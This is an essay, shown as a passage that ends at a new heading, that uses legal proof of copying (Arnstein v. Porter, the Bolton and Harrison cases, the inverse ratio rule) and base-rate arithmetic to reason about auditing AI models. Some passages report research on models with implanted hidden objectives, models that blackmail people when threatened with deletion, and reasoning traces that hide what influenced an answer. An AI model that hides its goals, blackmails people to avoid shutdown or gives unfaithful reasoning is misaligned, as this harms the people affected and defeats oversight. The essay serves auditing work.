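# Inferring hidden causes from behavior: what legal proof can teach auditors of AI models

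## Hidden causes in court and in AI models

Courts often have to decide facts that nobody observed. When a songwriter denies copying an earlier song, or an employer gives a reason for dismissing someone, the court cannot look into that person's mind to check. Over centuries, judges have worked out rules for inferring such hidden causes from what people did and the circumstances in which they did it.

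People who audit AI models have a similar problem. An auditor may want to know whether a company trained its model on a particular novel, or whether the model pursues a goal that it does not disclose. An auditor outside the company often cannot see the training data or the model's inner workings, and so has to argue from what the model writes and does. Demand for such work is growing. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

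### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Lawyers divide evidence into direct and circumstantial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, publishes instructions for judges to read to juries. One of them, *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as a witness's account of what they saw, heard or did. Circumstantial evidence is proof of one or more facts from which a juror can infer another. In the court's example, someone who wakes to a wet sidewalk may conclude that it rained in the night. But a garden hose left running could also explain the water, so jurors must consider everything else they know before concluding that it rained.

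Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, either direct or circumstantial evidence can prove any fact, and the jurors decide how much weight to give each item. In law, "circumstantial" does not mean weak, though it often does in everyday speech.

Copyright cases depend heavily on circumstantial evidence. In *Proving Copying*, Balganesh and Menell (2022) explain that direct evidence of copying is usually an admission by the defendant or, rarely, an eyewitness account. When the defendant denies copying, courts infer it mainly from the defendant's opportunity to encounter the earlier work and the similarity between the two works. Balganesh and Menell tie this kind of inference to probability. They explain that each fact makes the conclusion more or less likely, and that a fact that proves little alone can prove a good deal when combined with others. Suppose a songwriter once worked at a radio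 station that had received the plaintiff's demo tape. This is weak evidence of copying, since stations receive many tapes. A run of six notes shared by the two songs may also be weak evidence, but the two facts together are harder to explain as coincidence.

The closest thing to direct evidence about an AI model's training data would be the developer's records or an admission, but outsiders rarely have either.

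### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be before accepting a claim as proven. The U.S. Supreme Court laid out the three main American standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about a man whose mother had petitioned to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital.

The lowest standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely true than not. It applies in ordinary civil suits over money, where the two sides share the risk of a wrong decision about equally. Criminal trials require the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In those trials, society takes on almost all the risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. Courts use it in some civil fraud cases, for example, and in deportation, where a person stands to lose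 more than money. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution required this middle standard before Texas could confine Addington.

None of the three standards has an official number. People commonly read "more likely than not" as a probability above one half, and the other two are somewhere higher. The Court conceded that it had no direct studies of how jurors understand the differences.

### How a language model is made, and what an outsider can see

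A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the model's predictions are wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

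Developers then post-train the model. They train it further on examples chosen to improve it at particular tasks, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They may also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples.

No one writes down the model's behavior rule by rule. The finished weights contain no index of what each document contributed and no readable list of goals. So even the developer, who has the data and the weights, may struggle to say why the model behaves as it does.

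An outsider usually has less to go on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- Black-box access means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
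- White-box access opens up everything, including the ability to train the model further.

External evaluators often get only black-box access to a model, with little technical information and only days to work when they might want weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With black-box access, an auditor can still ask a question a thousand times, change one word, ask it a thousand times more, and measure how the answers differ. But the auditor learns only how the model responds to the inputs somebody thought to try.

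Outside auditors have begun to get more access to AI models, though there are disputes over how much. Until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026 Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme, which includes four outside assessors, but judged it short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. By early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that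 a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers train models to do this because it helps the models solve harder problems, and auditors read the text for clues to what caused an answer. Outsiders cannot always see it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, found that OpenAI gave users summaries of the reasoning and withheld the raw text, while Anthropic left it out by default for some of its strongest models.

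The text also doesn't always match what produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer, and in 11.8% of them neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. The problem may be getting worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A chain of thought is therefore circumstantial evidence about the computation behind an answer.

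### What influenced the model, and what is it trying to do?

Auditors ask two different questions about hidden causes. The first is what influenced the model in the past. A novelist may suspect that a company trained a model on her books, or a developer may suspect that a rival distilled its model. Both are asking about training influence, which is the effect of particular training data, including another model's outputs, on a model's behavior. Whether the novel was in the training data has a yes-or-no answer, and someone at the company may have the file that settles it. How much the novel changed the model's behavior is harder to say.

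The other question is what the model is trying to do. Auditors can define this by behavior, without assuming that the model has a mind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including some it did not encounter in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. They compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly pursuing another goal.

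Asking a model directly may not reveal its hidden behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. The researchers know the correct answer because they implanted the behavior. No such answer key exists for a model that nobody has tampered with, so *Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of why models take suspicious actions, adopted agreement among independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

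The Supreme Court drew much the same distinction in *Addington*. It reasoned that proof beyond a reasonable doubt works in criminal trials because they concern "specific, knowable facts," such as whether the accused committed the act. Whether a man is mentally ill and dangerous depends on how experts interpret his behavior, and the Court doubted that a state could ever prove it to the criminal standard. Asking whether a book was in the training data is like asking whether the accused committed the act, while asking what a model is trying to do is closer to the psychiatrist's question. An auditor who demands the same certainty for both may never answer the second.

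### From a flagged model to a probability

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective. A test flags 90% of the models that have one and 5% of the models that do not. If the test flags a model, how likely is that model to have a hidden objective?

It is tempting to say 90%. Counting out 10,000 models gives a very different answer.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
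| No hidden objective | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged models, 90 (about 15%) have a hidden objective. The test is good, but models without a hidden objective are so much more common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the real cases.

The base rate is how common the suspected cause is before anyone considers the evidence, in this example 1 in 100. The false positive rate is how often the test gives a positive result when the cause is absent, here 5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the cause is present, divided by its probability if the cause is absent, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.

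The likelihood ratio is convenient because it multiplies the odds. Before the test, the odds of a hidden objective were 1 to 99. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. That is still well below "more likely than not", the lowest of the courts' three standards. If 1 model in 10 had a hidden objective, the same flag would raise the probability to 67%. In the garden hose example, if people leave hoses running more often, a wet sidewalk is more probable without rain, which lowers the likelihood ratio for rain.

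A second test can strengthen a weak case. If it also flags the model, is as accurate as the first, and errs independently, the odds rise to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%. This calculation illustrates Balganesh and Menell's point about combining facts. But if both tests respond to the same harmless quirk of the model, their errors are not independent, and the second flag adds almost no evidence.

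Real tests can be weaker than the invented one. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses the question of influence by testing whether a text was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, and the method looks for signs of this using only the continuations that a model writes. Across commercial models, it flagged on average 42% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 8. A flag therefore raises an even chance that the text was in the data to about 89%, but raises a 1 in 100 chance to only 8%. Because the method misses 58% of training texts, a negative result is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use the text.

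Nobody knows the base rate for hidden objectives. The 1 in 100 above is made up, and *AuditBench* cannot supply a figure because all of its models were built to hide something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behavior in models, argues for starting out skeptical and lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have benign explanations. It also recommends keeping the false positive rate low, because investigations take a lot of labor. In the example above, auditors would open 495 fruitless investigations to find 90 real cases. How high the probability must be before anyone acts is a separate choice, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

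### Rerunning the event, and understanding the actor

A court cannot rerun the disputed events by having the songwriter write the song again without having heard the earlier one. An auditor can often do something similar with a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. The blackmail looked like self-preservation. The researchers removed one instruction from the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Researchers at Anthropic, writing about their own tests of interpretability tools, made the general point that anyone who can sample a model can find out what it would have done under a changed prompt by running it with that prompt.

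An incident can be rerun only if someone saved the full transcript and the state of the files, and even that may not be enough if the model was interacting with live outside services. Reruns also help less with questions about how training data influenced a model. The clean way to learn how a model would behave had it never seen a certain novel is to train it again without the novel, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

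Courts have their own advantage, because jurors have long experience with people. The Ninth Circuit's instruction tells jurors to use "reason, experience, and common sense", and they already know a fair amount about why people copy and lie. That knowledge may not carry over to models. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given fake search results that defamed Anthropic, it made up different ones. In an employee, this would look like covering for the company. Few jurors would have thought of the explanation Anthropic's investigation found, which was that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and had learned in training to ignore such attacks. A model may not even have a single coherent motive to find. Reruns let an auditor test a rival explanation easily, but somebody has to think of it first, and experience with people is a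 poor guide to which explanations to consider.

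## How courts infer copying from access and similarity

American courts infer copying by a method that draws heavily on a 1946 lawsuit against the Broadway songwriter Cole Porter. The composer Ira Arnstein accused Porter of taking music from several of his songs. Porter denied copying anything or having had access to the songs. The trial judge called Arnstein's story "fantastic" and ruled for Porter without a trial. Arnstein appealed, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sent the case to a jury.

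### Did the defendant copy, and did the defendant take too much?

In *Arnstein v. Porter*, Judge Jerome Frank (1946) explained that a plaintiff must separately prove that the defendant copied from the plaintiff's work and that the defendant took too much. The second element, called improper appropriation, is required because the law permits some copying.

The two questions call for different evidence. Jurors could hear musical experts analyze the songs when deciding whether Porter copied. Whether he took too much depended on how ordinary listeners would react, because a popular songwriter earns money by pleasing them, so the experts' "refined ears" didn't matter on that question.

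Only the question of copying requires inferring a hidden cause. The jurors can judge whether Porter took too much by listening to the songs. An auditor who asks whether a novel influenced a model is asking something like the copying question. Proof of influence doesn't settle whether the developer did anything wrong by using the novel.

Frank also set out how access and similarity combine to prove copying. If the two works have no similarities, no amount of access proves copying. If the plaintiff has evidence of access and the works are similar, the jury decides whether the similarities are enough to prove copying. If the plaintiff has no evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking that the two composers could not have reached the same result independently.

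The judges listened to recordings of Arnstein's and Porter's songs and found similarities, but too few to support an inference of copying on their own. With enough evidence of access, the same similarities would be sufficient. Arnstein had some evidence of access, since more than a million copies of one of his songs had sold and other pieces had gone to radio stations, publishers and band leaders. So whether the similarities were sufficient depended on facts outside the music, such as sales and distribution to radio stations. Arnstein lost before the jury, and the Second Circuit upheld the result in a second, much shorter opinion, *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946).

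### What counts as access

Access is a reasonable opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant actually saw or heard it. Judge Nelson (2000), in *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton*, required more than a "bare possibility" of access, since in some sense anybody might have heard anything. She described two ways to prove access by circumstantial evidence. A plaintiff can trace a particular chain of events, such as the defendant's dealings with a record company that had the song, or show that the work circulated widely, for example through record sales and radio play.

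That case shows how little evidence can be enough. The Isley Brothers, a well-known rhythm and blues group, released the single "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1966. It reached number 110 on a *Billboard* chart of songs just below the top 100. In 1991 the singer Michael Bolton had a hit with a song of the same name, which he had written with Andrew Goldmark. A jury found that Bolton and Goldmark had infringed the Isley Brothers' copyright and awarded $5.4 million.

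In 1966, Bolton was 13, Goldmark was 15, and both lived in Connecticut. Three disc jockeys testified that they had played the Isley Brothers' song on radio or television, though two of them had worked mainly in Philadelphia and Chicago. Bolton had listened to rhythm and blues since he was 10 or 11. Ronald Isley testified that when they met in 1988, Bolton told him, "I have all his stuff."

On the other side, three experts in rhythm and blues, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, said they had never heard of the song. Bolton produced old copies of *TV Guide* suggesting that the programmes never aired in Connecticut. Nelson conceded that the evidence of access was weak and that the appeals court might not have reached the jury's conclusion, but the court upheld the verdict because a reasonable jury could have found access. The decision is therefore a useful guide to what courts will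 accept as evidence of access, but it is poor evidence that Bolton heard the song.

### Similarity that is evidence of copying

For decades courts used the phrase "substantial similarity" both for likeness that helps prove copying and for likeness that shows the defendant took too much. Balganesh and Menell credit the law professor Alan Latman with identifying the confusion. In 1990 he proposed the term "probative similarity" for likeness that is evidence of copying.

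Probative similarity can come from material that copyright doesn't protect. Nineteenth-century courts, for instance, put great weight on errors that two books shared. Suppose two city directories give the same wrong house number for a dentist. Copyright doesn't protect the number, but it is hard to see how the second compiler arrived at it without using the first directory or some earlier source of the same error.

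What matters for proving copying is how often such a likeness would occur if nobody had copied, and a long list of resemblances can be weaker than one odd one. In the Bolton case, the shared title was nearly worthless by itself, because the Copyright Office had registered 129 songs called "Love Is a Wonderful Thing", 85 of them before 1964. The Isley Brothers' expert relied instead on a combination of five features, none of which copyright protects individually:

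- the phrase built around the title, with its words, rhythm and pitch
- a shifted cadence
- the instrumental figures
- the relationship between verse and chorus
- the fade at the end

Bolton's own expert admitted that he had not found this combination in any earlier song. That supports the inference of copying, but how strongly depends on how thoroughly he searched.

### Copying without knowing it

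Courts will infer copying even when they believe the defendant's denial. The best-known example involves former Beatle George Harrison, whose 1970 song "My Sweet Lord" closely resembled the Chiffons' 1962 recording "He's So Fine".

In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Owen compared the two songs note by note. "He's So Fine" has a short phrase, sol-mi-re, four times, then a second phrase, sol-la-do-la-do, four times, with a grace note in the second repetition. "My Sweet Lord" also has the first phrase four times. It has the second phrase three times, followed by a different passage of about the same length, and the grace note appears in the same place. The harmonies are identical. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert said that he had never come across the sequence elsewhere.

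Access was easy to show. "He's So Fine" had spent five weeks at number one in the United States. It had also been one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963, and a Beatles song was number one in one of those weeks.

Harrison said he began the song after slipping away from a press conference in Copenhagen, by playing two alternating chords and fitting the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. The rest emerged over the following week and in a London recording studio, where the singer Billy Preston was making an album. Harrison couldn't remember how the crucial notes had come about. The judge questioned him about it for forty pages of transcript and concluded that neither Harrison nor Preston had been aware of using the earlier song, but still held Harrison liable. The judge thought a combination of notes had pleased Harrison because his subconscious knew it had already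 worked in a song he did not consciously remember.

Judge Learned Hand had already held in 1924 that a composer who uses another's song is not excused by the fact that "his memory has played him a trick."

Copying in this sense is a causal relation between two works. The later work must have come from the earlier one, whatever the composer believed or intended. This makes copying one of the easier legal concepts to apply to a language model, since nobody has to decide whether the model knows or intends anything. A model's output denying that it was trained on a book should also carry little weight, since even Harrison's sincere denial was not reliable evidence of where the notes had come from.

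Owen also never worked out who had introduced the notes. Preston may have contributed the second phrase and the grace note, but he too must have known "He's So Fine", so whose idea they were made no difference to the outcome. An auditor may likewise be able to show that a text influenced a model without establishing which copy did so, or at what stage of training.

However, the theory of subconscious copying weakens a defense. If honest people can copy without knowing it, honest testimony does little to help the accused, and the other evidence has to be good. Against Harrison it was very good, because he had almost certainly heard the song and the likeness was detailed and odd. The case against Bolton relied on the same theory, even though the gap was more than twenty years and the earlier single had never reached the top 100. The most suggestive evidence was a tape of the songwriting session,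 on which Bolton asked Goldmark whether the song they were writing was Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". Bolton had offered the tape to show that they had written the song independently. The trial judge thought jurors could take the question to mean that Bolton was drawing on a song he couldn't place and had misnamed it. That reading is possible, but a careful songwriter who had copied nothing might ask the same question.

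### The inverse ratio rule

In *Arnstein*, similarity too weak to prove copying by itself was enough when combined with evidence of access. Courts turned this into the inverse ratio rule, under which stronger evidence of either access or similarity reduces how much of the other a plaintiff needs to prove copying.

Balganesh and Menell illustrate the rule with an example about a library. Suppose the only evidence of access is that the defendant belonged to a library that owned the plaintiff's book. That proves very little, but it may be enough if the similarities between the two books are extensive. If the similarities are slight, the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of access, such as a record showing that the defendant borrowed the book.

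The rule can also hurt plaintiffs. A federal judge in New York named it in 1954, in a case where the plaintiff hoped to prove copying with less similarity. The judge found only a "bare opportunity to copy" and concluded that the similarity came from a source both writers had used.

The trouble began in 1977, when the Ninth Circuit decided *Krofft*, a case that the makers of a television show had brought against McDonald's. The court took a rule about proving copying and applied it to the question of whether the defendant had taken too much. Its new test for infringement left out whether the defendant had in fact copied. A plaintiff had to show access and substantial similarity, and strong evidence of access lowered the degree of similarity required. Balganesh and Menell trace the mistake to a leading copyright treatise, which had used "substantial similarity" loosely to mean any likeness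 that was less than striking.

That makes no sense, because how easily someone could have heard a song has no bearing on how much of it they took. In a later case, the photographer Jacob Rentmeester said that Nike had used his picture of the basketball player Michael Jordan as the model for its own photograph and its "Jumpman" logo. Nike conceded copying for the sake of argument but replied that it had taken nothing protected. Rentmeester argued that since access was certain, the court should require less similarity. In 2018 the court held that the inverse ratio rule helps only to prove copying, so it doesn't apply once a defendant concedes copying.

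Two years later, the Ninth Circuit abolished the rule in the western states in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The plaintiff, Skidmore, owned the copyright in the song "Taurus" and said that Led Zeppelin had copied it in "Stairway to Heaven". Jimmy Page, the band's guitarist, testified that he owned an album containing "Taurus" but did not know the song. The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus", but that its original elements were not similar enough to those of "Stairway to Heaven". Skidmore argued on appeal that the trial judge should have told the jury about the inverse ratio rule.

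The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for abandoning the rule. Nobody could say how much access made up for how much missing similarity, and the court's own judges had applied the rule inconsistently for decades. Taken to its limit, the rule implied that complete access could prove infringement with no similarity at all. It also seemed to let some plaintiffs win with less than a preponderance of the evidence, and it most helped the owners of popular works, which everybody has access to.

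The court added that access means less than it used to, because a plaintiff might now establish it merely by showing that a work was available on demand through a service like YouTube, Netflix or Spotify. The judges said that access could still be circumstantial evidence of copying, but could never prove substantial similarity.

Balganesh and Menell reply that the court was right to reject the *Krofft* version of the rule but wrong to reject the original. They argue that, as a way of proving copying, the rule simply describes how circumstantial evidence works, because access and similarity each change the significance of the other. They also dispute the court's claim that four other federal appeals courts had rejected the rule. They point out that the Second Circuit was still applying it in 2003 and that two of the others had only declined to require it. The fourth, in Chicago, accepts that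 strong similarity can make up for weak evidence of access, but has never endorsed the reverse.

The original rule would not have helped Skidmore. He won on access but lost because the jury found too little similarity in the protected parts of the song, and the rule did not address that question.

### Putting numbers on access

Probability makes the disagreement easier to judge. Let *a* be the chance that the defendant had access to the earlier work, and *c* the chance that the defendant copied it if they had access. Nobody can copy a work without access to it, so before anyone compares the two works, the chance of copying is *ac* and the odds are *ac*/(1 − *ac*).

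The comparison then gives a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a close likeness if the defendant copied, divided by its probability if the defendant did not. The ratio is easy to get backwards. Balganesh and Menell give the right formula, but they introduce it by describing the probability of copying given the evidence, which is what the calculation is meant to find.

The preponderance standard requires better than even odds. We multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio has to be greater than (1 − *ac*)/*ac* to meet the standard. Suppose *c* is 0.1, so 1 in 10 people with access would copy. The last column of the table shows the result when the similarity has a likelihood ratio of 50.

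| Chance of access (*a*) | Chance of copying before comparing the works | Likelihood ratio needed to pass even odds | Chance of copying if the likelihood ratio is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 9% | about 10 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 19 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 999 | 5% |

Under the inverse ratio rule, the more likely it is that the defendant had access to the original work, the less similarity is needed to infer copying. The similarity needs a likelihood ratio of only about 10 when access is very likely, but about 1,000 when access is very unlikely. The same similarity between two songs can therefore leave copying probable or very improbable, depending on how likely access was.

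The standard of proof is the same in every row of the table, so the rule still requires a plaintiff to prove copying by a preponderance of the evidence. Complete access also doesn't prove copying when there is no similarity. In the table, certain access brings the chance of copying to only 10%, and a complete lack of similarity would lower it further, since people who copy usually produce something similar.

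The Ninth Circuit also quoted a critic who denied that more access makes copying more likely. The critic is partly right. The chance of access can't rise above 1, so once it is clear that a songwriter heard a song, evidence that it also played in every supermarket can't raise that chance further. Balganesh and Menell say that fifty hearings are better evidence of copying than one. That may also be true if repetition fixes a tune in the memory, but then the repetition raises *c*, not the chance of access.

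The figure of 0.1 for *c* is invented, and probably far too high for most disputes about songs. A professional songwriter has heard thousands of songs and can't have had a 1 in 10 chance of copying each of them in a given composition. Only the product of *a* and *c* matters, so if either is ten times smaller, the likelihood ratio for the similarity must be about ten times larger. If *c* is 0.001, that ratio must be about 1,110 even when the chance of access is 0.9. This gives some support to the court's worry about popular works, because a jury that hears a lot about a song's fame and doesn't consider how rarely people copy the songs they hear will be too quick to find copying.

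Abolishing the rule also has a drawback. The Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction that the court's committee revised in September 2025, has no sliding scale. A plaintiff must prove by a preponderance of the evidence either that the defendant had access and the works are substantially similar, or that the similarity is striking. Suppose the chance of access is 0.3, *c* is 0.1, and the similarity has a likelihood ratio of 100. The chance of copying is then about 76%. But jurors who decide access first, without considering the songs, will find it less likely than not, and the plaintiff will lose unless they consider the similarity striking. The instruction also still uses "substantial similarity" as part of the proof of copying, which is the wording that caused the original confusion.

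### When a model has had access to almost everything

The same arithmetic shows how strongly proof of access supports a finding of copying. Everyone who copied a work had access to it, so the likelihood ratio for proof of access is 1 divided by the chance that someone who didn't copy had access. With *c* at 0.1, if only 1 songwriter in 100 would have come across a song, proving that the defendant came across it multiplies the odds of copying by 111. If 99 in 100 would have come across it, the same proof multiplies the odds by only 1.01. The court in *Skidmore* was right that access proves little when everything is available online, and the inverse ratio rule, properly applied, leads to the same conclusion.

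A language model trained on much of the public web is an extreme case, because access is nearly certain for almost any text that has been on the open web for years. Suppose a novelist whose first chapter is on her website sees a passage in a model's output that reminds her of it. She gains almost nothing by showing that the developer could have collected the chapter, because the developer could also have collected millions of other texts unrelated to the passage.

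Her case needs very strong similarity even though access is nearly certain. The table requires a likelihood ratio of only 9 when *a* is 1, but it assumes that 1 in 10 of those with access would copy. A model learns from billions of examples or more, so before anyone compares the texts, the chance that a given passage of output derives from one particular chapter is tiny. If that chance is one in a million, the similarity needs a likelihood ratio of about a million. Several hundred identical words might be enough, but a shared plot twist would not.

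The calculation changes if she asks only whether the chapter was in the training data. Here *c* is the chance that the developer used a page that it could have collected. For a popular page this may be well above one half, and access alone then makes it more likely than not that the model trained on the page. The rule in *Arnstein* that access without similarity proves nothing is sound for deciding whether one work came from another, but wrong for deciding whether a text was in a dataset.

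Access can still help distinguish cases when a text was never public. If a model reproduces part of an unpublished manuscript, whether the developer could have obtained it matters a great deal. Dates can matter even more, because they can rule out access. If a text first appeared after the developer had finished collecting data, and the model couldn't look it up, no amount of similarity can show that the model learned from it.

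Sometimes a plaintiff has evidence of the copying itself, as well as of the opportunity to copy. Balganesh and Menell note that such evidence has historically been rare, but that courts have begun to rely on it in lawsuits over internet downloads, where the plaintiff can link the copying to the address of the defendant's computer. A website's owner may be able to do something similar by checking the server's records for visits from a developer's web crawler, the program that collects pages. A recorded visit shows that the developer fetched the page, but not that it trained a model on it. Without such records, a claim that a model's output came from a particular public text depends almost entirely on the similarity between them, and so on how often that similarity would arise in some other way.

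## Coincidence, common sources and independent creation

Two works can resemble each other even though neither was based on the other. The resemblance may be due to chance, or the subject may have left both makers little choice, since most drawings of a bee will show wings. Both makers may also have used a common source, such as an old folk tune or a published theorem. A defendant who offers one of these explanations is usually claiming independent creation, which means making something similar without using the earlier work.

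### When similarity alone is enough

Ronald Selle sold clothes in Chicago and played in a three-piece band. In 1975 he wrote a song called "Let It End" and later mailed it to fourteen music publishers. Eleven sent it back and three never replied. In 1978 he heard his teenage neighbor playing the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", recognized the melody as his own, and sued.

Selle had almost no evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard his song, so he relied on striking similarity, a likeness so close and unusual that it can prove copying without separate proof of access. His expert, Arrand Parsons, compared the songs note by note and found that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's opening eight bars matched the Bee Gees' notes in pitch and position. But Parsons's background was in classical music, and he admitted that he did not know how much similarity is usual among popular songs. He could not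 testify that only copying would explain the match. Selle conceded that his melody had something in common with the Beatles' "From Me to You" and with earlier Bee Gees songs.

The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the judge's decision in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), holding that a similarity is striking only if coincidence, independent creation and a common source cannot explain it. Parsons had shown how alike the two songs were but could not say how alike two unrelated pop songs tend to be, and without that comparison 24 matching notes are weak evidence of copying.

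The court also required some evidence that the Bee Gees might reasonably have heard the song, however similar the two songs were. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the court's definition, because if only copying can explain a likeness, the defendant must have had access, whether or not anyone can show how.

Judge Richard Posner, of the same court, dealt with this problem in *Ty v. GMA Accessories* (1997). Ty, which makes Beanie Babies, sued GMA over a beanbag pig named Preston that looked very much like Ty's own pig, Squealer. Posner wrote that a similarity close enough to make copying highly probable is itself evidence of access. He read *Selle* as a warning that a similarity can be striking without being suspicious, because two identical works may both be copies of something that anyone is free to use. So to support an inference of access, the later work must resemble the earlier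 one and nothing else its maker could have drawn on. Neither toy looked much like a real pig, the obvious candidate for a common source, and GMA pointed to no fictional pig that Preston resembled. Ty won a preliminary order against GMA. Posner added that a defendant can still rebut the inference by disproving access or by showing independent creation.

Auditors can apply Posner's test to a model's output. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, its output matches the version in a particular history textbook word for word, but thousands of other copies would explain the match equally well. To show that the model learned from the textbook, an auditor would need the output to reproduce something that appears only in that textbook, such as a misprint.

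### Access without copying

Sometimes a defendant had the chance to copy and produced a similar work, but did not copy. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian* (1971), two jewelry companies sold jeweled gold pins shaped like bees. The Kalpakians had access to Rosenthal's pin, but said they had designed theirs by studying real bees and books about bees. The trial judge ruled for the Kalpakians, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling. Access and similarity allow a court to infer copying but do not require it to. The two pins were no more alike than any two jeweled bee pins have to be, so there was little reason to doubt the Kalpakians' account.

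Independent creation is a complete defense to a copyright claim, even if the two works are identical. Under patent law, however, someone can infringe a patent without ever having heard of the invention.

Independent creation is hard to prove because people must show where an idea did not come from. George Harrison's sincere account of writing "My Sweet Lord" failed to do that. Records made at the time are more persuasive. The Bee Gees produced a work tape from the French studio where they had written "How Deep Is Your Love" in January 1977, and several people described the sessions. Selle challenged none of this. But a tape shows only how a song developed once someone began to play, not whether the first phrase came from a half-remembered record.

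### Commonplace phrases

In the English case *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), the songwriter Sami Chokri, who performs as Sami Switch, said that the very short "Oh I" phrase in Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You" copied the "Oh why" hook of his 2015 song "Oh Why". Sheeran and his co-writers sought a court declaration that they had not infringed.

Both phrases climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale that is very common in popular music. Mr Justice Zacaroli found similarities and significant differences between them. He thought the melody was so short, simple and obvious in its setting that Sheeran would not have needed to look for it in another song. Chokri had tried to get "Oh Why" to Sheeran through people who knew him, but the judge thought the evidence that it reached him was speculative. He found that Sheeran had not copied the phrase, either deliberately or subconsciously.

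Zacaroli treated the ordinariness of the phrase as evidence about whether Sheeran had copied it. In a separate American case, the owner of an interest in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" objected to the chord progression and rhythm of Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud". In 2024 the Second Circuit held that copyright did not protect that combination of two common musical building blocks. On that reasoning, Sheeran would not have infringed copyright even if he had deliberately taken the combination from Gaye.

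Courts often treat these two points as one, because the same fact supports both. In *Rosenthal*, the likeness between the bee pins was weak evidence of copying, and the court also held that Rosenthal could not own the idea of a jeweled bee. But either point can be true without the other. The wrong house number shared by two city directories is good evidence of copying, although copyright does not protect it. Two essays may also quote a page from the same recent novel. Copyright protects the page, but the shared quotation is poor evidence that one essayist copied the other, since both could have read the novel.

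Only the first point matters to someone asking what influenced a model. A developer may win a lawsuit because nobody owns a mathematical method, but that doesn't show where the model got the method.

### Making evidence of independence in advance

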